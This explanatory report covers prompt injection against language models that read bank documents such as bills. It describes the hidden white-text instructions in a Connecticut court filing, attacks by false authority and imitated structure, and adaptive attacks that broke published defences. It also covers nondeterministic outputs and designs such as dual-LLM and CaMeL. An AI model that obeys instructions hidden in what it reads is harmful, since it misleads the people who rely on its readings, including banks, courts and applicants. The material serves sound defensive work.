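| Defence | False authority: label | False authority: summary | False authority: advice | Imitated structure: label | Imitated structure: summary | Imitated structure: advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
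| None | 68% | 49% | 34% | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| Marked fields | 15% | 44% | 11% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Marked fields and filter | 22% | 35% | 21% | 22% | 27% | 8% |
| Marked fields and fixed output | 33% | 24% | 20% | 16% | 38% | 10% |

Averaged over all tasks and classes of attack, the success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 17.3% with marked fields, 13.2% with the filter and 11.8% with fixed output. But an attacker has no reason to use classes that fail. If the attacker uses the most effective class for each task, the average success rate is 68% with no defence, 43% with marked fields, 26% with the filter and 30% with fixed output. The filter's slight advantage over fixed output on this measure is within the margin of error.

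Restricting the output may even have made labelling less safe. False claims of authority succeeded in 15% of cases with marked fields alone and in 33% when the model also had to choose from a fixed set of labels. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the model gives more weight to the claim when it has few answers to choose from, but they didn't test this explanation. Whatever the reason, a fixed set of labels can't protect a system if one of them is the answer the attacker wants.

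Summaries were the most vulnerable, and their failures were harder to detect. With no defence, text that imitated the system's structure succeeded in 96% of summaries. These summaries left out the attack or made it sound harmless, but none explicitly labelled the entry benign, so software that searched for the word "benign" would have missed the failures. The model described the attacks adequately when the added text was a command disguised as encoded data, so the failures were not simply the result of poor summarising.

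False claims of authority are hard to classify as either false data or instructions. For example, a false log entry that an administrator has approved the activity is partly false data, and a new human analyst might believe it too. But the analyst could check with the administrator, and could wonder why an approval would appear in a field that website visitors fill in.

The rates are probably a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Pandey and Bhujang also wrote a simulated analyst based on earlier research, which predicted that direct commands would succeed 92% of the time in the labelling task with no defence, but the actual rate was zero. Attacks that worked on older models had stopped working by 2024, and newer models may likewise resist false authority. The logs were also artificial, which could have made the attacks either easier or harder. A real attacker might succeed more often,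 because the attacker in this study never saw a result or tried a second version.

### A hidden instruction in a court filing

In August 2026, a Connecticut judge sanctioned a man for hiding instructions to AI systems in his court filings. Koebler (2026) reported the case for 404 Media in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, and *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), an alert from the law firm Harris Beach Murtha, describes it in detail.

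A man representing himself in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group* filed a motion on 24 July that contained white text on a white background. According to SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026), the type was three points high, about a quarter of the usual size. In it, the man instructed any AI system reading the motion to agree with it and to treat an earlier ruling against him as an error.

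Judge Walter Spader noticed odd blank areas while reading the filings on paper. The court warned about hidden text and set a hearing, but the man hid more messages in later filings, including one on the morning of the hearing. He told the judge that he had been checking whether the court's AI really read his documents, and that the later messages were a joke. On 6 August the judge withdrew his right to file electronically, but his lawsuit continues.

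The judge based the sanction on the duty to be honest with the court, which applies whether or not the text influenced a model. The case therefore shows that people try this attack outside laboratories, but not how often it works. Opposing lawyers were possible targets as well as court staff, because lawyers increasingly use AI to summarise the other side's documents, and a hidden instruction could distort a summary without the lawyer noticing.

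PDF text extraction picks up the white text, but OCR does not, because it reads the page as drawn and white letters on a white background leave nothing to recognise. Murray's tool can therefore find hidden prompts by comparing the two outputs. Harris Beach Murtha's alert is wrong to say that OCR would also pick up the text.

Judge Spader found no American precedent and looked to a decision by a Brazilian labour court. Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* describes a Brazilian case in which the court's own AI flagged the hidden text and the lawyers received a $16,000 fine.

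An applicant for a bank account or a loan can hide instructions in documents much as a litigant can. Courts publish their decisions, but a lender that finds a hidden instruction in a payslip can reject the application and has little reason to tell anyone. Public cases are therefore a poor guide to how often people try this on banks.

A successful injection can do more damage if the model has access to other data. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an outsider extract data without the user doing anything.

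### Turning the document into an image

Liu and Ming recommended defending against split-view PDFs by giving models only images of the pages. These images leave out white text on a white background but still include any instructions in visible print. Researchers have found, though, that models follow printed instructions less often when they receive them as images.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined this in November in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, using 191 document questions and six models. They gave each model the same document as text and as page images, with an instruction injected into the document. The instruction was to add a marker after the answer, put the answer in a special format, or replace it with a fixed phrase. The researchers told the models in the prompt that the document was untrusted.

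The table shows how often each model followed the instruction, first in text and then in images.

| Model | Add a marker | Change the format | Replace the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.78% → 5.01% | 71.72% → 11.35% | 98.73% → 77.96% |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.95% → 0% | 72.12% → 0% | 29.53% → 1.12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 93.97% → 47.27% | 97.85% → 59.79% | 30.57% → 0.24% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.10% → 4.48% | 61.63% → 1.92% | 0.24% → 0% |
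| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.87% → 0.61% | 89.26% → 6.69% | 3.60% → 0% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2.46% → 0% | 5.11% → 0% | 0.93% → 0% |

The average success rate across the six models fell from 63% to 10% for adding a marker, from 66% to 13% for changing the format, and from 27% to 13% for replacing the answer. Qwen accounts for almost all of that last 13%, as it still replaced its answer in 77.96% of cases. Replacing the answer is the closest of the three to what the applicant with the old bill wants, so a bank that used Qwen and looked only at the averages would badly underestimate its risk.

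Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, followed at most 5.11% of the instructions even when they were in text. That is lower than Gemini's rate for images on two of the three tasks. A bank's choice of model could matter more than its choice between text and images. But each figure comes from a fixed set of instructions, and a low rate doesn't show whether Haiku recognised where the text came from or had learned to reject instructions of this kind.

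Images protected the models partly because of how the researchers produced them. Larger type and higher resolution each raised Qwen's rate of replacing answers by more than 25 percentage points. A bank needs sharp images so that the model can read small digits, but sharpness also makes injected instructions more effective. Wording and position mattered too. When the attacker could try up to eight versions, Qwen and Gemini lost most of their protection against adding markers and changing formats.

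Rendering also lowered some models' scores on questions that required combining two pieces of evidence. Qwen's score with images was only 62% of its score with text, and GPT-5-nano's was 89%. All six models answered the original questions about as well from images as from text.

Inability to read the printed instructions explains only some of the cases in which models ignored them. When the researchers asked Gemini to copy out the injected passages about markers and formats, it did so correctly for more than 90% of images, although it followed far fewer of them. When the user gave permission to carry out instructions in the document, Gemini followed all of them. A prompt that gives the model broad permission to do what a document asks can therefore remove its protection against injected instructions.

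Converting the images back to text also removed much of the model's greater resistance to instructions in images. For markers and formats, Qwen followed 1.11% of the instructions in images, but 41.80% when it received an OCR transcript of the same pages. A bank that runs OCR first, as Sun Finance does, gets no benefit from that resistance.

Liu and colleagues also looked inside Qwen to see where it held the instruction. When they blocked the rest of the model from using the instruction's tokens, Qwen no longer followed instructions in text. Blocking had little effect on instructions in images, because the image encoder had already spread the instruction into the tokens for other parts of the page. Masking a suspicious region inside the model may therefore be too late. If the bank can find the region, removing it from the page before encoding avoids this problem.

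### Filters, training and attackers who adapt

Defences against prompt injection often try to detect suspicious text, mark untrusted material more clearly, or train the model to ignore instructions in that material. Pandey and Bhujang found that marking and filtering can help. David C expects such measures to make attacks harder, but advises developers to distrust any product that promises to stop them.

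Researchers usually test a defence on a fixed set of attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and change the attack until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one, using several search methods that included automated trial and error and attempts by people. Some of the defences were against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get forbidden output from a model. The researchers bypassed all 12, with success rates above 90% for most, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

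In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues found the same pattern for AI agents. They tested eight defences against instructions injected into outside material and overcame all of them, with attack success rates above 50%.

A person trying to pass off an old electricity bill won't have these researchers' skills or computing budget. But an attacker needs to find a working instruction only once and can then sell it or reuse it on many applications. The bank can make such an instruction harder to find by limiting how many documents one person may submit and by not explaining its rejections. These measures help less if the attacker can practise on the same model elsewhere.

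The results also don't show that all defences are equally weak, since a filter that stops everyone except a determined expert still reduces the number of successful attacks. But it is a mistake to assume that the bank will face the near-zero success rate measured in a fixed test. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, describes a benchmark in which an attacking model sees the earlier replies and changes its approach. When only the first attempt was counted, success rates were between 0 and 1%, so a conventional test would have made the defending models look almost perfectly safe.

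### What the newest models resist

AI companies now publish their own figures, which are improving. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. In coding tests of the related Claude Fable 5, adaptive attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that summarised Anthropic's report. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test in the document, but warned that it was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

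OpenAI's October figures cover direct injection, where the user types the malicious instruction, and indirect injection, where it arrives in outside material such as the bank's electricity bills. Cross reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but 97.13% of indirect ones, which is the relevant figure for a bank.

Results also vary with the setting. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and repeated attempts succeeded far more often. Reading one bill and returning a date is a narrower task than operating a computer, so attacks on the bank's system could succeed much less often. The bank would still have to measure the rate itself, because none of these company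 tests involved extracting dates from bills.

*FrontierBreach*, PromptArmor's benchmark of long office tasks, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor, like other security vendors, has an incentive to find weaknesses, while model developers have an incentive to report strengths. The attacks are still evidence that the remaining weaknesses matter outside simple tests, even if the vendor's choice of tasks makes the success rates hard to generalise.

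If GPT-6 Sol's indirect rate applied to the bank, about 29 of every 1,000 malicious bills would get the result the attacker wanted. That might be acceptable if the model only sorts bills into folders, but it is harder to accept if the model's record is enough to open an account, because every error would favour someone trying to deceive the bank. David C advises organisations that can't tolerate the remaining risk to consider whether a language model suits the task.

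## Different answers to the same input

A language model can return two different records for the same electricity bill, even if nobody has changed the file, a behavior engineers call nondeterminism. As a result, two parts of a bank's software may act on different readings of one bill, and an applicant whose bill fails today may pass with the same bill tomorrow.

### Four sources of variation

The most familiar source of different answers is random sampling. In the earlier example, a model at a temperature of 1 read 04/05/2026 as a date in May in 73% of runs and in April in the rest. Developers can remove this randomness by setting the temperature to zero. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) points out that even a sampled answer is repeatable if the developer fixes the model, the prompt, the settings and the state of the random number generator.

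The arithmetic inside the model can also change with the number of other customers using the server, even at a temperature of zero.

Answers may also change when a company replaces a model or updates the software around it. The same model can behave differently at two providers, as GPT-5.4 did in Liu and Ming's tests of split-view PDFs. A bank that logs only the model's name would miss that difference.

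Finally, a model may change its answer because of differences in the input that shouldn't matter, such as a second scan of the same page or, in Lee and colleagues' tests, misspellings elsewhere on the page. Hydari and Iqbal add that developers may change the input without noticing. If the software adds the current time or retrieved documents to the prompt, a repeated request is not identical to the first.

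### Why addition depends on order

Computers store most fractions and very large numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest. In single precision, a common 32-bit format, the numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect. The order of a sum therefore changes the answer:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Language models usually run in 16-bit formats, which round more coarsely. A busy server can turn this rounding into a different answer as follows.

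1. The server groups requests from several customers into a batch and processes them together. The size of the batch depends on how many requests are waiting.
2. To score the next token, the graphics processor (GPU) adds up long lists of products. In a large batch, each of its cores can do a whole sum. In a small batch some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and then combine their partial totals.
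3. Splitting a sum changes the order of the additions. The rounding changes too, and the token scores differ slightly.
4. Usually one token is far enough ahead for this to make no difference. If "05" and "04" are almost tied as the month, however, the small change can reverse their order, and the model then writes the other month even at a temperature of zero.
5. One changed token can then alter the rest of the output.

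### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post, identified batch size as the main reason the same input can produce different answers. Each customer sees variation because the other customers' requests keep changing, which changes the batch size. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests gives the same answers. Many engineers had blamed the GPU's parallel cores, which can finish their work in an unpredictable order, but when the company repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical every time.

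The company asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace, and eight continued with "New York City".

Both birthplaces are correct, so this test measured changes in wording, not errors. The bank's record might also end before the 103rd token. A short record gives the model's outputs fewer chances to diverge, but if the bill is hard to read, two readings of its first digit could be almost equally likely.

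The company removed the variation by rewriting the GPU software to add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. For example, ordinary software might divide 1,000 values into four groups of 250 one time and a different number of groups another time. The new software fixes the group size, so it always makes three groups of 256 and one of 232. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

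The batch-invariant software was slower, though the company had not tried hard to optimise it. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, built on this work the same month.

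### How large the effect is

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at a temperature of zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Accuracy varied most for a small reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. On a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. With so few problems, each answer changes the accuracy by more than three points. On a set of 500 problems, the model's standard deviation was 1.04 points.

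In one pair of runs, the model was choosing between "know" and "have". One set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. The other gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so the model chose "have" instead, by a hundredth of a percentage point.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, looked at these probabilities directly. They ran each test 50 times on four models and found that probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably between runs, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly moved. The formula for token probabilities explains why. If only two tokens are in play at a temperature of 1, and the leader has probability *p*, a small change Δ in the gap between their scores changes *p* by about

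*p*(1 − *p*)Δ.

If Δ is 0.1, a token at 50% moves by 2.5 percentage points and a token at 99% by only 0.1.

A low-confidence reading may therefore change when the bank repeats it, but a high-confidence misreading will usually stay the same. If the model misreads a smudged surname as a common one with 99.9% probability, asking again is very unlikely to expose the mistake. Fu and colleagues suggest estimating the risk of variation from the token probabilities in a single run. A bank could also use these probabilities to send dates with several similarly likely readings to an employee, though this would miss the high-confidence errors too.

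In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured how close the scores of a model's top two tokens must be for batching to change which one it prefers. They compared a very small model's choices when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. The preferred token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions (0.19%). Every change occurred where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart, which was true of only 4.3% of positions.

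They also found that the effect of batching depended on the length of the text. Batching changed the gap between the top two scores at more than half of the positions in texts of 256 tokens, but at none in texts of 512 tokens, because at that length the software happened to add the numbers in the same order with or without batching. A bank that tested only documents of one length could wrongly conclude that its system was deterministic.

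### Remedies and their costs

Yuan and colleagues recommend doing the calculations in single precision, which almost eliminated the variation in their tests. Their software still stores the model in a 16-bit format to save memory. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw no changed tokens in single precision, but estimate that running everything that way takes roughly twice the memory and computing time.

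Another method repeats only the risky steps, where the top two scores are close, using slower but more consistent arithmetic. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty cite earlier work in which repeating 18.56% of one model's steps made its outputs consistent. Their own method trains the model to widen the gap between its top two scores. On school mathematics problems, it cut the share of outputs that changed with batch size from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. They could only train models with fewer than half a billion parameters, so the trade-off may differ for the models that banks use.

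All of these remedies require controlling the server or the model. A bank that buys access through a provider's API usually controls neither, so it should assume that a second reading of the same document may differ from the first.

### When a model disagrees with itself

A parser differential occurs when the same input is interpreted in two different ways, normally by two programs. A nondeterministic model can cause one by itself, because it may interpret the same input differently each time. Suppose a bank uses a model to read the address on a PDF bill, then checks that address. Later, the service that mails payment cards sends the same PDF to the same model and uses the address from the second reading. If the two readings differ, the card may go to an address the bank never checked.

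Language models may read the same document twice without anyone planning it. If a request times out after the model has answered, the software may send it again. Another team's service may extract the data again because that is easier than finding the stored record. An AI agent may reopen the document just before it acts.

Suppose each reading independently gives a value that passes the check with probability *a*, and otherwise gives one that would fail. The chance that the first reading passes and the second supplies a failing value is

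*a*(1 − *a*).

This is zero if the model always gives the same answer, and it reaches its maximum of 25% when *a* is one half. In the sampling example, where the model chose May 73% of the time, it is 0.73 × 0.27, or about 20%. At a temperature of zero it would be far smaller for most documents, but the applicant chooses which document to send and could send an ambiguous one.

### Reading once

The bank can prevent this mismatch by reading each document once, storing the record, and making every later step use the stored record instead of the file.

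When the bill arrives, the software computes the file's hash, which changes if anyone alters the file. It stores the hash with the model's record, the model version, the prompt and the settings. The validation code checks that record and marks it approved. The card service then receives the record's ID and looks up the approved address. It cannot access the PDF or call the model. If the record is missing, the service stops.

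If the bank needs a new reading, for example because the first was incomplete, the software should create a new record and repeat every check. It shouldn't copy a missing date from the second reading into the first record, because the combined record would contain values that the model never produced together. The same rule applies when an employee corrects a field.

Reading the bill once keeps the bank's actions consistent, but if the model misreads the address, every later step will use the wrong one. The bank can still run a second reading to flag possible errors, as the separate compliance system did with the date 04/05/2026. If the two readings differ, an employee should look at the bill, but the software should never take a value from the second reading without checking it again.

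### Trying again

An applicant can also benefit from variation by submitting a document repeatedly. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the bank wrongly accepts an outdated bill 0.5% of the time, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of at least one wrongful acceptance in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.005 and *n* = 200, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. A limit of three attempts would reduce it to about 1.5%, but 200 applications under different names would bring it back to about 63%.

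If someone uploads exactly the same file again, the software can recognize it by its stored hash and return the earlier record without running the model. A new scan of the same document has a different hash, so the bank should also compare the new record with the applicant's earlier ones. If an applicant's second bill differs from the first only in its date, an employee should see both.

The formula's weak point is that it assumes the attempts are independent. If the model is nearly certain to read a particular bill correctly, 200 attempts will achieve little, whereas if it confidently misreads the bill, the first attempt will probably succeed.

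### What repeated attacks achieve in practice

Published tests of prompt injection show that repeated attempts are not independent of each other. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on the model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

These figures come from a Gray Swan benchmark. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, the benchmark draws on a fixed pool of attacks that had already worked on several models. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly attributes the figures to adaptive tests in coding environments. The system card reports those tests separately, with much lower success rates.

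The table compares the published results with what the formula predicts from the rate for a single attempt. "Fixed" means the attacks came from an existing collection.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, fixed | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, fixed | 4.7% | 63.0% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, adaptive, coding, extended thinking | 0.3% | 10.0% after 200 | 45% |
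| Claude Opus 4.5, adaptive, coding, standard thinking | 0.7% | 17.5% after 200 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | over 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer fixed benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5, newer fixed benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat, which also reports that 57.1% of attacks still succeeded within 200 attempts with safeguards on. The last two rows come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, published in July 2026. By then, Anthropic had stopped using the older benchmark because its models scored nearly perfectly on it. In September, the company described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on the newer benchmark.

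Repetition helped the attacker in every row, but always less than independence would predict. The likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. If the success rate *p* varies between situations, the average chance of at least one success can't exceed the prediction from the average rate:

1 − E[(1 − *p*)ⁿ] ≤ 1 − (1 − E[*p*])ⁿ,

where E means the average over situations.

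Anthropic's adaptive tests of Opus 5 show this clustering. With extended thinking and no extra safeguards, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts on a graphical interface succeeded, or about 15. All the successes came from one of the 14 scenarios, where about one attempt in 13 worked. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, about nine scenarios would have had at least one success. In the coding tests, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and the successes came from 13 of 40 scenarios, compared with about 27 expected under the same assumption.

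The bank's average attack success rate could be low even if an attack works fairly often on one type of bill. An attacker who finds that type has no reason to try any other. The bank should therefore report its test results by document type and look closely at the type with the highest success rate.

Narisetty and colleagues conclude that a defence that keeps weakening under repetition reduces incidents but doesn't cap them. The published numbers support this, even though the newest rates are much lower. Anthropic points out that its adaptive tests favour the attacker, who practises on the test scenarios and makes many attempts without being caught. Limiting submissions removes part of that advantage.

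### What researchers have demonstrated

Researchers have shown that models give different answers to identical prompts at a temperature of zero. Batch-invariant software eliminated the differences, which is strong evidence that batch size is a major cause. Repeated attempts also clearly make prompt injection against AI agents more likely to succeed.

The claim that an attacker could use this variation to deceive a bank is still an inference. None of these studies measured how often a second reading changes a date or an address on an identity document or a bill, and none showed an outsider passing a check with one reading and profiting from another reading by the same model. The Android and certificate attacks show that this pattern is dangerous when two ordinary programs disagree, and nothing about a language model would make it safer. But an attacker who exploits a model's variation has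 to rely on chance, whereas the Android attacker could count on the same result every time.

The resubmission example is also hypothetical. In the injection tests, attackers usually had many different attacks, so the results don't show how much an attacker gains by resubmitting the same file. Reading each file only once is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and prevents accidental mismatches.

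### Voting among several readings

If one reading may be wrong, the bank could take three and accept the value that at least two of them share. Suppose each reading is wrong 5% of the time, the errors are independent, and wrong readings always give the same wrong value. The majority is then wrong with probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

Voting works even better if wrong readings can differ from each other, because three different values produce no majority and the bill goes to an employee. Voting would also make resubmission less effective by cutting the chance of wrongful acceptance from 0.5% to about 0.0075% per attempt. The chance that at least one of 200 independent attempts succeeds would be only 1.5%.

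In practice, a model often repeats the same error each time it reads the same input. Suppose that 4% of bills cause the same misreading every time, and that random slips bring the total error rate to 5%. Voting removes nearly all the slips but none of the repeated errors, so about 4% of the results are still wrong. Fu and colleagues' measurements suggest that a single model's confident misreadings are mostly repeated errors.

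Using different models should help with some of these errors. In Gardella and colleagues' archive, for example, models invented different words for an unreadable region, so a vote would have exposed the error. But different models can also fail together. If they share an ingestion stack, as the Anthropic models in Liu and Ming's tests seemed to, they could all agree on text that isn't on the page. A hidden instruction could also influence every model that reads it. If it succeeds on 70% of readings, voting raises its success rate to 78%.

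The bank can measure how much voting helps by counting how often its readers make the same mistake on the same document. It should vote before storing the record. If it votes on each field separately, the result may be a combination of values that no single reading produced, so the validation code has to check the final record as a whole.

### Whether determinism helps

Determinism makes problems easier to investigate. If a customer disputes a decision, an investigator can run the stored bill through the same model and check whether it produces the stored record. If it doesn't, someone may have changed the record, the model or the prompt. Developers can also test a new prompt on old documents and know that any change in the output comes from the prompt.

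Nobody can audit a very large model by reading its parameters, so Hatta (2026) argues in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that outsiders have to check whether the declared inputs produce the claimed result. Hatta writes mainly about how developers build models, but the same reasoning applies to a bank's records. An auditor who can repeat the model's reading of a record doesn't have to take the bank's word for what the model produced.

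Setting the temperature to zero is not enough to replay a model's answer. The bank also has to keep the exact input, the prompt, the settings and access to the same version of the model, and the server's arithmetic has to be consistent. If the provider retires the model, the stored record will still show what the bank acted on, but nobody will be able to reproduce the answer.

The main objection to determinism is that the model can repeat the same misreading every time, as with the date on the American supplier's bill. Random variation might have produced some April dates and alerted the bank. Determinism can also make an attack more reliable, because an attacker who privately finds a document that deceives the model can expect it to deceive the bank's copy if the set-up is the same.

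A deterministic model can also be inconsistent across similar files. It gives the same output every time it runs on the same file, but it may give a different output for a new scan of the same bill. An applicant who fails with one scan can upload another, and the model may extract a different date from it.

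## Designs that keep the trust decision outside the model

A bank that reads each bill once and stores the record will act consistently, but the record may still contain whatever date a hidden instruction specified. Filters and training make this less likely but don't rule it out. Security engineers have long handled components they can't trust by putting a separate check between the component's output and anything that matters. Since 2023, researchers have built several systems that do this for language models. These systems are good at preventing a document from triggering an action that nobody requested, but they help much less when the decision to carry out a requested action depends on the document's contents.

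### The reference monitor and the integrity rule

In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a reference monitor, a program that checks every attempt to use a protected resource against a policy. Narisetty and colleagues use Anderson's three requirements as a checklist for defences against prompt injection. Applied to the bank, they are:

- The system must always invoke the monitor. If the website opens accounts through the monitor but a script for failed applications does not, an attacker can use the script.
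- Nobody outside the bank's control may be able to tamper with it. A model that reads applicants' files must not be able to edit the policy.
- It must be small enough for people to verify. A few dozen lines of code that compare fields can meet this requirement, but a second language model that judges the first one can't.

The monitor also needs a policy. Kenneth Biba's integrity model of 1977 supplies the central rule, which is that a component that has read untrusted data may not authorise a high-trust action. Write I(*c*) for the trust level of a component *c*, I(*d*) for that of some data *d*, and I(*a*) for the level that an action *a* requires. When *c* reads *d*, its level becomes

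min(I(*c*), I(*d*)),

and it may take the action only if I(*c*) ≥ I(*a*). A model that has read an applicant's bill falls to the level of the bill, so it can't open an account, however good the model is.

The only way to raise a value's trust level is endorsement, where a trusted person or rule declares that particular value good enough to use. Without endorsement, the bank could never act on anything an applicant sent.

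### Six design patterns

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) apply a similar rule to AI agents. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current models, so each of their six patterns restricts what the agent can do.

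| Pattern | How it works | What an outsider's text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Influence the choice, if the outsider writes the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading any untrusted data | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each file and returns a restricted answer, which other software combines | Get its own file misclassified |
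| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text | Change the values that the second model extracts |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program in advance, and the program calls tools and isolated models | Change the values that the program passes along |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence whatever happens before the deletion |

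The last column matters most for document checking. In several of the patterns, the outsider can no longer control the agent's actions but can still partly control the values the agent uses.

### Two models, one of which never sees the document

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023. Suppose a bank employee asks an agent to mail a payment card to the address on an applicant's electricity bill.

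1. The request goes to a privileged model, which can use tools but never reads untrusted text.
2. The privileged model plans the steps: fetch the bill, extract the address, and order the card.
3. An orchestrator, which is ordinary code, gives the bill to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return text.
4. The orchestrator stores the extracted address under a name such as $ADDRESS and tells the privileged model only the name.
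5. The privileged model orders a card for $ADDRESS, and the orchestrator fills in the real address when it calls the card service.

If the bill contains a hidden instruction to order five cards or email the customer list, the quarantined model may follow it, but it has no tool to do either. The privileged model never receives the instruction. The quarantined model could still return a false address, and the orchestrator would send the card there.

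The pattern also fails when the plan depends on the document's contents. An agent told to order the card only if the bill is less than three months old needs information about the bill's age, but the privileged model receives only a variable name.

### Typed messages between the models

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the quarantined model can send the privileged model a few kinds of data that can't carry an instruction: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. The provider's structured output feature enforces the format. Free text, such as a name, stays in a variable that the privileged model can't open.

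A message may contain several such values, but the developers limit the length of lists because a long enough list of numbers could encode a sentence. A careful developer would limit the size of each number for the same reason. The bank's quarantined model could safely send a bill's year, month and day as three small numbers, and the privileged model could calculate the bill's age from them.

Jacob and colleagues built three agents with this design and compared each with an ordinary version.

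| Agent | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, typed messages | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, typed messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Calendar scheduling | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Software bug fixing | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

The shopping and scheduling agents lost no performance, because a few numbers or time slots contain all that the privileged model needs. A bug report is harder to reduce to numbers and fixed choices. The bug-fixing agent's quarantined model could pass on the type of bug and the suspicious lines of code, but not the reporter's explanation, and the agent fixed about a third fewer bugs. Finding a workable message format for that agent also took considerable trial and error.

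### CaMeL and the history of each value

Debenedetti and colleagues' CaMeL extends the two-model design by having the privileged model write a program for the whole task before the system reads any untrusted data. A special interpreter runs the program and attaches a record to every value, listing its sources and who may read it. The interpreter carries these records through each calculation and checks them against a policy before the program calls a tool. An address from an applicant's bill would therefore still be marked as coming from the bill when it reached the card service, even if the program had reformatted it.

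Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, travel, messaging and banking tasks and 629 combinations of a task and an attack. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's published results show that it solved 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection of the kinds it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

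Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a larger drop in task completion when they reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks alone. With GPT-5.2 and the policy checks off, it completed 32 of 48 runs. With the checks on, it completed 18 (37.5%), as it did with a second model. The samples are small and the researchers were comparing CaMeL with their own system, but a study of another defence also found a large drop in performance on banking tasks.

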